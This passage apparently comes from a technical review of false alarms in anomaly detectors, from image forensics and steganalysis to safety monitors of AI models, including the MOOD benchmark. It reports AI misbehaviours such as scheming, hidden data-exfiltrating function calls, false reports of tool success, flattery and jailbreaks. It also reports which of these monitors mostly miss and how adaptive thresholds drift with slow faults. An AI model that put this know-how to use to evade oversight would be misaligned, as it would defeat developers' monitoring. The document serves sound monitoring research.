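Thresholds do sometimes still work on new data. On two other tests, Gao's activation monitors stayed within their limits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robots controlled by AI models, reports that scores on successful runs looked much the same for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so thresholds set on the familiar ones seemed to work for both.

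### Limiting the share of false flags

Developers can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false-discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false, instead of the false-positive rate. To keep the false-discovery rate at or below 10% in a batch of m sessions, a team sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the k sessions with the lowest p-values. If nearly all the sessions are benign, about m × p of them should have a p-value of p or less by chance. When p is the k-th lowest p-value, the cutoff keeps m × p at or below a tenth of k, so at most about a tenth of the k flags should be false.

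Bates and colleagues proved that this works with conformal p-values, even though every p-value in a batch depends on the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, all the new sessions look more unusual than they are. This dependence invalidates some other methods, such as Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values in a batch to check whether it contains any outliers. The test should raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary batches, but with large samples and three times as many new items as calibration items, it raises one on 20.5%.

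The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that in the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, 80 of the harmful ones score higher than every session in the calibration set. The procedure can flag them only if the lowest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), is no more than about 0.1 × 80/1,000,000, or 0.000008, so the calibration set would need well over 100,000 benign sessions. With a much smaller set, the procedure would probably flag nothing.

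The 10% is also only an average, so a particular batch of flags may contain many more false ones. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this by bounding the actual share of false flags. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold, with a chosen level of confidence, for the developers' particular calibration set. In their example with 1,000 calibration items and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 rises to about 0.038. With these higher p-values, the monitor would miss more real outliers.

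For AI monitoring, the bigger difficulty is the definition of a false flag. Bates and colleagues call a flag false only if the item came from the same distribution as the calibration data, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines outliers in the same way. If all the calibration sessions were in English, a harmless session in Swahili is an outlier, and flagging it counts as a success. Almost all of a team's flags could be harmless Swahili sessions, and the procedure's guarantee would still hold.

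### When benign data change

Developers can also watch for when new data stop resembling the calibration set. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this with four classifiers that score prompts for safety, including Llama Guard 3. The method compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the shares of the two sets that lie below a given score. To choose a threshold, Leong ran the method on 50 benign streams, recorded the largest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

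Each of the 800 test cells contained 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as reworded harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). In 694 cells, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a separate control stream of only benign prompts. With the shorter window, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average.

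The other 106 cells all had false alarms, not missed changes. The monitor raised an alarm before the change in 68 of them and on the control stream in 45, including 7 where it did both. On the control streams, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. Some of that spread could be noise, since the 97th percentile of 50 numbers depends on the top two or three. The control prompts also overlapped with those Leong used to set the threshold, so the rates on fresh data could be higher.

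These rates are per stream of 500 prompts, not per prompt. A service that handles 100,000 prompts a day would process 200 such streams, so a 2% rate would mean about four false alarms a day.

Ordinary variety in benign prompts caused many more false alarms. When Leong mixed benign prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Real traffic might trigger more false alarms than this mixture did, because Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier itself scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing.

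An alarm from this method shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the change is harmless. The alarm went off both in the main experiment, where most of the new prompts were harmful, and in the mixed traffic, where the new prompts were not harmful. An alarm also doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate, and Leong did not measure whether it had.

After an alarm, developers could try to correct the calibration set by giving more weight to old items that most resemble the new ones. Leong tested a version of this, and it had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. The program that estimated resemblance separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the same minimum weight. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions first solved the problem for two classifiers on one type of change.

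A threshold can also adjust itself, rising after alarms and falling during quiet periods to keep the alarm rate on target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that such thresholds hold the rate steady under any kind of drift, but they adapt to slow faults as well as harmless changes. If an agent gradually began to cut corners in more and more sessions, the threshold would rise with the scores, and the monitor would still flag only 1% of sessions.

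#### Ignoring small changes

A developer may expect some change, for example after updating a model, and want an alarm only if the change is large. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this. The original and updated models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates every answer, for example for toxicity. The test then works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets on differences between the two sets of scores, using a small neural network trained on the earlier rounds. It raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. Developers can therefore check the test after every batch of prompts without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

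The tolerance, ε, is the largest change the developer is willing to ignore. For each prompt, the test divides the gambler's return by e^ε, so betting on a difference smaller than ε loses money on average. Richter and colleagues chose ε by measuring changes they considered harmless. Changing a model's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038 on their distance scale, and adding worked examples to translation prompts moved its translation scores by about 0.0072. Developers could set a tolerance for other benign artifacts this way, if they can reproduce them.

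With no tolerance, the test gave false alarms less than 5% of the time when it compared a model with itself. The researchers also ran it on versions of the model whose safety training they had deliberately undone, and it detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original.

But the test checks only for a difference, whether for better or worse. With the tolerance at 0.0072, it nearly always raised an alarm within 100 prompts when Richter and colleagues replaced the model with a much better translator. A developer could compare the average scores afterwards to see whether the model had improved. That works for translation or toxicity, but Richter and colleagues say measuring deception this way is still an open problem. They also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that may not appear in general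 testing.

### One threshold or several

When an artifact comes from something lasting and easy to identify, such as a language, developers can give the affected sessions their own threshold. With a single threshold, a false-positive rate of 1% is an average over all benign traffic. If 1% of benign sessions are in Swahili, a monitor could flag all of them and no other benign sessions, and still meet the target. Gao reports a milder example, in which a monitor gave false alarms in 2.67% of benign cases overall but in two of the 14 (14.29%) that involved the messaging service Slack. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate the rate for Slack precisely.

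Separate thresholds can even out the rates, but each needs its own calibration data. If every group must satisfy the 3/n rule, 20 groups need 20 times as many benign sessions as one. With 20 groups, there is also a good chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all k bounds at once, developers can replace 0.05 with 0.05/k, a correction that Painsky gives for several kinds of event. The bound becomes −ln(0.05/k)/n, or about 6/n for 20 groups.

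| Target false-positive rate | Benign sessions for one threshold | For 20 thresholds, 95% confidence in each | For 20 thresholds, 95% confidence in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |

Five languages and four types of task make 20 groups, and a second version of the model makes 40. Each new version can also make the old scores unreliable, as happened with Shire and Kim's probe. If a monitor uses only prompts and the model's activations, developers can run their old prompts through the new version and rescore them. For an agent, they would have to repeat whole tasks.

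Some groups will be too small for any threshold. Gao's rule is to set none for these groups, so the developers have to decide how to handle those sessions. They could use the general threshold and accept an unknown false-positive rate, or have people read every session, which may be practical if the group is small enough.

Separate thresholds can also reduce recall. Suppose benign sessions score 2 points higher in Swahili than in English, but harmful sessions score the same in both. Raising the threshold for Swahili by 2 points would prevent the extra false alarms but also let more harmful Swahili sessions through. The method also works only for groups that the system can identify when a session arrives. It can look up the language or the model version, but a log garbled in some new way has no label, so the monitor will apply the threshold for ordinary sessions.

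## Laboratory tests of image forensics on innocently processed files

False alarms are easier to test for in photographs than in an AI agent's logs, where it is hard to collect every harmless fault that could appear. A researcher can take an untouched picture, shrink it, blur it or save it again, and know that any alarm it causes is false.

Many detectors of edited photographs are anomaly detectors that work within a single picture. They treat most of the picture as normal and flag any region that differs from the rest. Detectors of AI-generated pictures more often learn from labelled examples, as guard models do, although some are trained only on real photographs.

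### Traces of editing and generation

A camera's sensor adds faint noise fairly evenly across a picture, and a region pasted in from another picture may have a different noise level. One detection method cuts the picture into small blocks, estimates each block's noise from its finest detail, and groups blocks with similar levels. VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* that natural variation in fine detail can mislead this kind of method, so an untouched photograph of gravel might set off an alarm.

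A phone's own software can create the same trace. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes the artificial noise that an iPhone adds when it blurs the background in portrait mode. The background and the face may then have different noise, even though nobody edited the picture. Conversely, smoothing a whole picture can reduce the difference between a pasted region and its surroundings.

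Other methods look for traces of JPEG compression. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result, which mostly discards fine detail that people barely notice. Repeated saving discards more, until further saves change almost nothing. Error level analysis, a popular technique, saves a suspect picture once more and measures how much each part changes. A recently pasted region has usually gone through fewer saves, so it should change more than the rest. But if a messaging app recompresses the edited picture several times, every part may stop changing when saved, which removes the trace.

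*An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) explains that saving an edited video compresses it again, and that some detectors look for the marks this leaves. Trimming a holiday video and saving it can leave the same marks.

Some detectors rely on how cameras record colour. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. This leaves a regular pattern that a pasted region may interrupt, but resizing or strong compression can destroy the pattern across the whole picture. Pictures that never had the pattern are also a problem. Xiang and Acuna (2020), in *Scientific Image Tampering Detection Based On Noise Inconsistencies*, tested a detector of this kind on genuine western blots, which are laboratory images of protein bands. It classified only 51% of the patches correctly, so it flagged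 about half. A noise-based method got 84% right, and the paper's own method, trained on western blots, got 99%. However, the paper's whole collection contained only 51 genuine blots.

Learned detectors find traces in training data, or use a trace that a generator is known to leave. Many image generators work on a compressed description of a picture and turn it into pixels with the decoder of an autoencoder, a program that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) studies detectors that put a picture through such an autoencoder and check how much it changes. A generated picture hardly changes, because it has already been through the decoder, while a real photograph usually changes more. But a slightly blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose, so it may also hardly change.

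### Edited-image detectors on untouched photographs

Earlier surveys had tested editing detectors only on edited pictures. VidalMata and colleagues measured detection by ten methods on 993 pictures that experts had edited by hand, and also ran the methods on 3,925 clean photographs from the web and 2,778 frames from 38 untouched videos. They counted some web photographs as clean despite harmless changes, such as added contrast or a watermark.

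The methods give every pixel a suspicion score from 0% to 100%, and the average on a clean picture should be close to zero. The table shows that average and the AUROC for telling edited pixels from untouched ones in the larger set of edited pictures (50% is chance). The last column gives the results of a pre-processing step.

| Method | Trace | Web photographs | Video frames | AUROC on edited pictures | Video frames after pre-processing |
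|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLK | JPEG blocks | 31.5% | 28.9% | 59.1% | 24.5% |
| DCT | JPEG blocks | 45.4% | 48.5% | 59.2% | 44.2% |
| ELA | JPEG re-saving | 15.4% | 9.7% | 56.2% | 10.8% |
| CFA1 | Colour pattern | 57.3% | 64.4% | 55.5% | 76.0% |
| CFA2 | Colour pattern | 33.0% | 36.4% | 53.1% | 28.5% |
| NOI1 | Noise | 14.8% | 13.4% | 56.5% | 14.8% |
| NOI2 | Noise | 5.4% | 0.4% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
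| NOI4 | Noise | 2.5% | 1.2% | 49.3% | 0.9% |
| Mantra-Net | Learned | 5.4% | 7.7% | 63.0% | 6.4% |
| RGBN | Learned | 56.4% | 87.2% | 52.7% | 75.7% |

These figures differ widely, but they are not false-positive rates, because the study did not set a threshold for calling a whole picture edited. RGBN, a neural network, gave pixels in untouched video frames an average suspicion score of 87%. The colour-pattern methods also did badly on the video frames, probably because video compression had disturbed the pattern they rely on.

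VidalMata and colleagues conclude that noise-based methods are the most dependable. Two of the three raised little suspicion on clean pictures, but they were also close to chance at finding edits, and NOI4 was slightly below it. A method that rarely flags anything will do well on clean pictures even if it can't detect edits. Mantra-Net is arguably the best of the ten methods. It raised fairly little suspicion on clean pictures and had the highest AUROC, though that was still a weak 63%.

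The pre-processing step was another neural network, which redrew each picture before a detector examined it. VidalMata and colleagues trained it on 577 of the edited pictures to reproduce the content while making edited patches less like untouched ones. On the clean video frames, suspicion fell for seven methods and rose for three. On edited pictures that the network had not seen in training, AUROC rose for six methods (by about 8 points for RGBN) and fell for four (by about 7 points for Mantra-Net). The network sometimes distorted the untouched part of a picture and left the pasted part alone, which could lead a detector to flag the wrong region.

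### Phones that share a fingerprint

Forensic examiners also try to identify the camera that took a picture. Manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a sensor slightly more or less sensitive to light than it should be, and these errors form a pattern that examiners use as a fingerprint. To estimate it, they subtract a smoothed copy from each of several dozen pictures and combine what is left. They then check how well the noise in a new picture matches the fingerprint, using a score called the peak-to-correlation energy:

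score = (correlation at the best alignment)² / (average squared correlation at other alignments).

A score above 60 conventionally counts as a match. On older cameras, fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons with the wrong camera scored that high, and courts have accepted such matches as evidence.

Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, checked whether this still held for newer devices. They collected more than 33,000 Flickr pictures taken with 372 phones and 114 cameras, and compared pictures with the fingerprints of other devices of the same model. For about two-thirds of the phone models and resolutions they tested, fewer than 1% of comparisons gave a false match. But the rate was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at 12 megapixels, and 27.4% for the Huawei Mate 20 Pro at 20 megapixels.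 It was over 60% for one Fujifilm camera model, and the serial numbers in the files confirmed that those pictures came from different cameras.

The likely cause is that devices of the same model process pictures in the same way and leave a shared pattern on top of each device's own. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most false matches involved portrait mode. The Mate 20 Pro had no false matches at its full 40 megapixels, so its false matches may come from how it produces smaller pictures. Iuliani and colleagues found no clear cause for the false matches on Samsung phones. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because many false matches scored higher than the typical true match.

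Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, looked for a better way to compare camera fingerprints. They tested 30 recent phones, comparing each picture only with phones of the same model and software version. To hold false matches to 5%, they needed a threshold of 1,527 for one group of iPhones and 2,652 for one group of Google Pixels, far above the usual 60. At 1,527, the method recognised only 11.2% of the true matches in the iPhone group.

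To correct for this, they subtract the picture's average score against the other phones in the group, which in effect gives each picture its own threshold. If shared processing raises all the scores by a similar amount, the subtraction removes most of that increase and leaves what is specific to one phone. At the same 5% rate of false matches, recall rose from 11.2% to 93.8% for the iPhones and from 50.8% to 60.0% for the Pixel group.

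The improvement would probably be smaller in a real investigation. The phone that took the picture was always in the group, so whenever the researchers tested a wrong phone, the average they subtracted included the right phone's high score. In a criminal case, the right phone might be missing from the group. Some groups provided only 40 comparisons with a wrong phone, so a 5% rate there means two false matches. Loison and colleagues consider the method unready for casework.

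### Hidden messages and unfamiliar cameras

Steganography hides a message in a file, for example by slightly changing a picture's pixels. Steganalysis is the search for such messages. Its detectors are usually trained on clean pictures, called covers, and copies that contain messages. They often make more mistakes on pictures from a different source, a problem known as cover-source mismatch.

*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019), a review, lists differences in sensors, camera settings, picture size and processing among the causes of mismatch between image sources. *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022) identifies processing as the main cause. Two sources can mismatch even if only one denoising setting differs, and differences in noise usually matter far more than differences in what the pictures show. This makes sense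 because a hidden message is itself a slight disturbance of the noise. A detector that has learned one camera's noise may mistake another camera's noise for a message, or miss a message that the other camera's noise conceals.

Some detectors are less sensitive to the source than others. *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (2015) tested detectors on pictures from cameras absent from the training data. The change badly affected an older kind of classifier, but a neural network had an error rate of only 5.16%. However, the sender had used the same secret key for every picture, which made the hidden messages much easier to find.

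Studies of steganalysis commonly report a single overall probability of error. This can show that a change of camera makes a detector worse, but not whether the detector raises more false alarms or misses more hidden messages.

### Generated-image detectors after compression and resizing

Pandey tested detectors of generated images by setting each one's threshold to flag 5% of real photographs, then slightly blurring a set of real photographs without changing the threshold. AEROBLADE, which scores pictures by how well an autoencoder rebuilds them, flagged 48% of the blurred photographs. It flagged only 57% of unblurred generated pictures, so it was almost as likely to flag a slightly blurred photograph as a generated picture. Déjà VAE-I, one of Pandey's own detectors, flagged 5.0% of the blurred photographs, and SimLBR, which was trained on 162,000 generated pictures, flagged 4.2%.

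Recompression had a different effect. When Pandey saved 300 real photographs at JPEG quality 75, a moderate setting, the two trained Déjà VAE detectors flagged 14.9% to 18.6% of them, while SimLBR stayed close to 5%. A detector that copes well with one kind of innocent processing can therefore do badly on another.

To measure missed fakes, Pandey also processed pictures from three generators and adjusted the thresholds to suit real photographs processed the same way. Déjà VAE-P, which compares each picture with a copy made by an autoencoder, missed 2.6% of unprocessed fakes, 5.3% of those shrunk to three-quarters of their width, and 27.1% of those enlarged by half. SimLBR missed between 8% and 13% under every condition.

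Blurring made detectors miss many more fakes, even where it caused no extra false alarms. With the threshold unchanged, Déjà VAE-I missed 12.1% of one set of generated pictures before blurring and 38.9% afterwards. For SimLBR, the share missed rose from 14.2% to 22.3%.

Many other tests report only a combined score for real and generated pictures, from which the false alarm rate can't be worked out. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on generated ones. When JPEG quality fell from 100 to 30, the balanced accuracy of a detector called GAPL dropped from 91.3% to 74.7%, while that of the paper's own detector, CuRe, dropped only from 92.8% to 90.4%. GAPL could have scored 74.7% by flagging about half of the real pictures and missing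 no fakes, or by flagging no real pictures and missing about half of the fakes.

The ensemble in *Fusion Under Component Failure* raised 66 false alarms and missed 40 fakes among 2,000 pictures. The pictures it got wrong were more compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the others. This is only a correlation, and the comparison pools false alarms with missed fakes. Plain scenes also take fewer bytes than detailed ones at the same JPEG quality, so the difference may partly reflect what the pictures show.

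#### Tests that hide the effect of processing

Test collections can have artifacts of their own. In GenImage, a popular collection, the real pictures are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs, a format that loses no detail. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a version of AEROBLADE on GenImage and found that heavy JPEG compression seemed to help, raising AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762. Compression had changed the generated pictures more, because the real ones had already lost detail to it. When Zhou and Wang saved all the pictures as high-quality JPEGs before the test, the apparent benefit halved, and most of what remained came from one old generator.

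A small rise in errors after processing can also give a false impression of safety if the detector already raised many false alarms. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) describes a test in which a system labelled camera pictures as camera, tampered, synthetic or retouched. It mislabelled 37.5% of the unprocessed pictures, mostly as tampered. Mild processing had little effect, and even denoising raised the share of wrong labels by only 4 percentage points.

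An overall false-alarm rate can be much lower than the rate for one group, as it was for Gao's Slack cases. Pandey shrank photographs from high-resolution cameras by various amounts to match the sizes of generated pictures, and set one threshold for all of them. Déjà VAE-I flagged 5.7% of the real photographs overall but 14.6% of those shrunk the least. When Pandey cropped the photographs instead of shrinking them, Déjà VAE-I's recall went from 4.4 points above SimLBR's to 9.7 points below it.

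#### Processing inside the phone

A phone may heavily process a picture before its owner sees it. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) explains that some phones now use generative AI for digital zoom and night photography, and that this can invent detail. Most of the invented detail is harmless, such as sharper edges or textures. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, argues that modern phones compute pictures rather than take them, and reports that most of the detectors it tested lost accuracy on iPhone photographs.

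If so, phones with more AI processing should cause more false alarms. von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested this with twelve detectors on phone photographs from the web and mostly found no such pattern. Compared with phones that use no AI processing, phones that use it heavily had a higher false-positive rate on two detectors, a lower rate on four, and no clear difference on six. They suggest that newer phones remove some of the noise that certain detectors mistake for a sign of generation. But almost none of the phones came out after 2020, so the result is weak evidence about the latest models.

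### Training on processed examples

The usual remedy is to add innocently processed files to the training data. Pandey trained detectors on real photographs and autoencoder copies of them, which stood in for fakes. The copies are slightly smoother than the originals, so a detector could learn to classify smooth pictures as fake. To prevent this, Pandey added a blurred version of each photograph, labelled as real, that had lost about as much detail as the copy.

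Adding blurred examples cut the share of blurred real photographs that Déjà VAE-P flagged from 39.9% to 4.0%, and the share that Déjà VAE-I flagged from 29.8% to 5.0%. But Déjà VAE-P's recall also fell by 8.6 percentage points, even though the fakes in that test were not blurred.

The remedy worked less well for compression and resizing. Pandey had already varied the JPEG quality of the training pictures between 70 and 100, yet recompressed photographs still caused false alarms at three times the intended rate. Pandey then trained a version of Déjà VAE on randomly resized and recompressed pictures. It missed 14.7% of enlarged fakes, down from 27.1%, but at a fixed threshold its false alarms on resized real photographs roughly doubled. On pictures from the web, it caught 48.1% of fakes, compared with 49.2% before.

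A detector can fail on a simple operation that nobody included in its training or tests. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares an original picture with a later version to check whether an AI model has redrawn it. In a test with 100 originals, it perfectly separated AI-altered versions from versions with mild JPEG compression or slight resizing. In a second test with 25 originals, it flagged every picture that the researchers had only cropped, because cropping moves the content and the detector was responding to movement rather than to AI processing.

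Steganalysis researchers have tried to cover more kinds of processing at once. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes two older approaches, one that trains a single detector on a mixture of sources and another that trains several and chooses the one whose training source most resembles the test pictures. *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* proposes studying processing steps systematically to select training sources that represent a wide range of processing.

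Researchers can also build training data to imitate the pictures they need to check. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024) does this by matching the pictures' noise statistics, and reports better results than traditional methods in some practical scenarios. The technique approximates all of a picture's processing with a single filter, which is often too simple. It also fails when the pictures under test were processed in different ways, so the paper suggests sorting them into groups and building separate training data for each.

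## Laboratory tests of anomaly detectors on language models

Researchers measured false alarms by altering harmless photographs and counting how many more were flagged, and the same method works for conversations. Feng and colleagues tried it with two simple detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and the other on perplexity.

### Mahalanobis distance, step by step

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long. Feng and colleagues take the list from the final layer at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole conversation. They calculate the centre and covariance of these lists over many safe conversations, then measure the Mahalanobis distance from that centre to the list for each new conversation.

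Suppose that each conversation has only two activations, and that five safe conversations give

(3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 5), (6, 7), (7, 6).

The centre is (5, 5). Each number has a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 1.6, so they tend to rise together. For a conversation that is a above the average on the first number and b above it on the second, the formula for the Mahalanobis distance becomes

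√((2a² − 3.2ab + 2b²) / 1.44).

| Conversation | Activations | Ordinary distance from centre | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest safe example | (7, 6) | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| New conversation A | (7, 7) | 2.83 | 1.49 |
| New conversation B | (7, 3) | 2.83 | 4.47 |

With a threshold of 2, the detector flags B but not A, although both are the same ordinary distance from the centre. B breaks a pattern in the safe conversations, where a high first number always came with a high second number, even though neither of B's numbers is unusual by itself.

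Scaling the distance can make a big difference. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), ordinary distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

Small harmless changes can add up across thousands of activations. With 3,600 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, normal items would lie about 60 from the centre, and only 1% would lie beyond about 61.7. If translation shifted every feature by 0.3, the typical distance would rise to about 62.6, and a detector with its threshold at 61.7 would flag around 90% of translated conversations. Real activations are less regular (Feng and colleagues report typical distances from 50 to 100), but the example shows how a detector could flag nearly everything that shares a harmless artifact.

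### Perplexity

A perplexity detector uses a language model to predict each token of a conversation from the tokens before it. If the model gave the actual tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. Feng and colleagues first trained their model on safe conversations, so that similar conversations would be easy to predict and would get low scores.

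Because the score is an average, it can miss a brief anomaly. In a conversation of 100 tokens, changing the probability of one token from 0.5 to 0.001 raises the perplexity from 2 to only 2.13, while changing 50 tokens from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it to 4.47. Feng and colleagues saw this in practice. Perplexity helped to catch extreme flattery, which contains many surprising tokens, but a lie about a failed function call contains only a few.

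### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues named their benchmark MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. Developers have already trained existing guard models on most known kinds of failure, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that deliberately left out seven kinds:

- jailbreaks
- false reports about function calls, such as claiming that a failed call worked
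- hidden function calls, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone
- insecure computer code
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection
- extreme flattery
- controlling advice, which subtly steers users into harming themselves

To check whether any of the seven kinds of failure had leaked into the guard model's training data, the researchers had a language model search for them. It found matches in less than 3% of the training conversations for six of the kinds, and in 7.8% for controlling advice. They attribute most of the matches to errors by the checking model. Controlling advice was also by far the easiest of the seven to catch, so it may not have been entirely new to the guard model.

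The combined system multiplies the anomaly detector's score by a weight and adds it to the guard model's score. The weight is the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and each threshold is set to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The table shows results for a guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The last row is a false-positive rate, and the others are recall.

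| Conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about function calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
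| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the above | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, but these published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

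Most of the improvement was in detecting jailbreaks and scheming. Even with Mahalanobis distance, the monitor caught only 2.7% of false reports about function calls, the failure in Feng and colleagues' main example.

The improvement also varies with the model and the threshold. Across six models, Mahalanobis distance added between 2.6 and 7.6 percentage points to average recall. With Gemma 2 9B, it added about 12 points at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 1.2 points at 0.5%. If that trend continues, the detector would add little at the much lower false-positive rates needed when misbehaviour is rare.

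### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the monitor flagged 98.4% of the translated ones when it used Mahalanobis distance. It flagged far fewer when it used perplexity, perhaps because the underlying model had learned some Swahili before Feng and colleagues trained it further.

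MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so a model that passed everything in that language, harmful or not, would also get the guard model's 0%.

Even a small amount of Swahili could nearly double a service's false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 benign conversations are in Swahili and the rest are familiar. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance would flag 990 of the familiar ones and 984 of the Swahili ones, for a total of 1,974, compared with 1,000 if all the conversations were familiar.

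The developers could get similar results without an anomaly detector. If they loosened the guard model's threshold to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, its average recall would be 44.1%, almost the same as with Mahalanobis distance at 1%. The guard model would flag 1,980 of the 99,000 familiar conversations, and probably few of the Swahili ones. Mahalanobis distance therefore has almost no overall advantage with this mix of traffic, although the two monitors may catch different failures.

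Another combination avoided most of the false alarms. Feng and colleagues asked a language model how certain it was that each conversation was acceptable, and added its uncertainty to the guard model's score. Average recall rose to 41.2%, and only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations set off the monitor. But the method slightly reduced recall with the smallest model they tested.

### Adding harmless examples to the normal data

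Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that the Mahalanobis detector treats as normal. The false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can "very easily remove false positives" after checking that the flagged conversations are benign.

This is largely right for a common artifact. In the example of 100,000 conversations, false alarms on Swahili would drop from 984 to 76, and total false alarms would drop to 1,066. The developers would not need to predict the problem, because about half of the flagged conversations they reviewed would be in Swahili.

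Rare artifacts are harder to fix this way. If an artifact appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations, collecting 20 examples takes about two million conversations. Each such artifact causes very few false alarms, but there could be many different ones. A thousand of these artifacts would together make up 1% of traffic, as Swahili did in the example, and could cause as many false alarms. Collecting 20 examples of each would mean finding and checking 20,000 conversations. Some artifacts might share a fix, but others, such as logs garbled in different ways, might have little in common.

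Even for Swahili, the remaining rate of 7.6% is more than seven times the 1% target. The test was probably also easier than real use. The test conversations were machine translations of the same sort of English conversation. If the 20 examples were too, they would be much closer to the test conversations than to what Swahili speakers actually write.

Adding unusual examples can also make the detector miss more harm. Suppose that 10,000 normal items vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 1, and the developers add 20 harmless items that lie 50 away from the centre. The standard deviation rises to about 2.4, so any item 50 away from the centre, on either side, is now only about 20 standard deviations out, even if it is harmful. Feng and colleagues found no loss of recall overall, but none of their harmful conversations were in Swahili.

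The 1% threshold depends on only the 22 or so familiar safe conversations, out of 2,160, that scored above it. A 0.1% threshold would depend on about two, so the benchmark can't reliably measure rates that low.

More varied labelled data might help more than adding an anomaly detector. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues also trained a guard model on the original data plus examples of the other six. On average, these guard models detected 51.8% of examples of the omitted failure, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model with Mahalanobis distance. Part of the gain came from similarities between the failures, especially the two kinds of dishonesty about function calls. A new failure might not resemble any in the training data, and recall on insecure code was only 1.9% even with the added data.

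#### A claim of success in 14 languages

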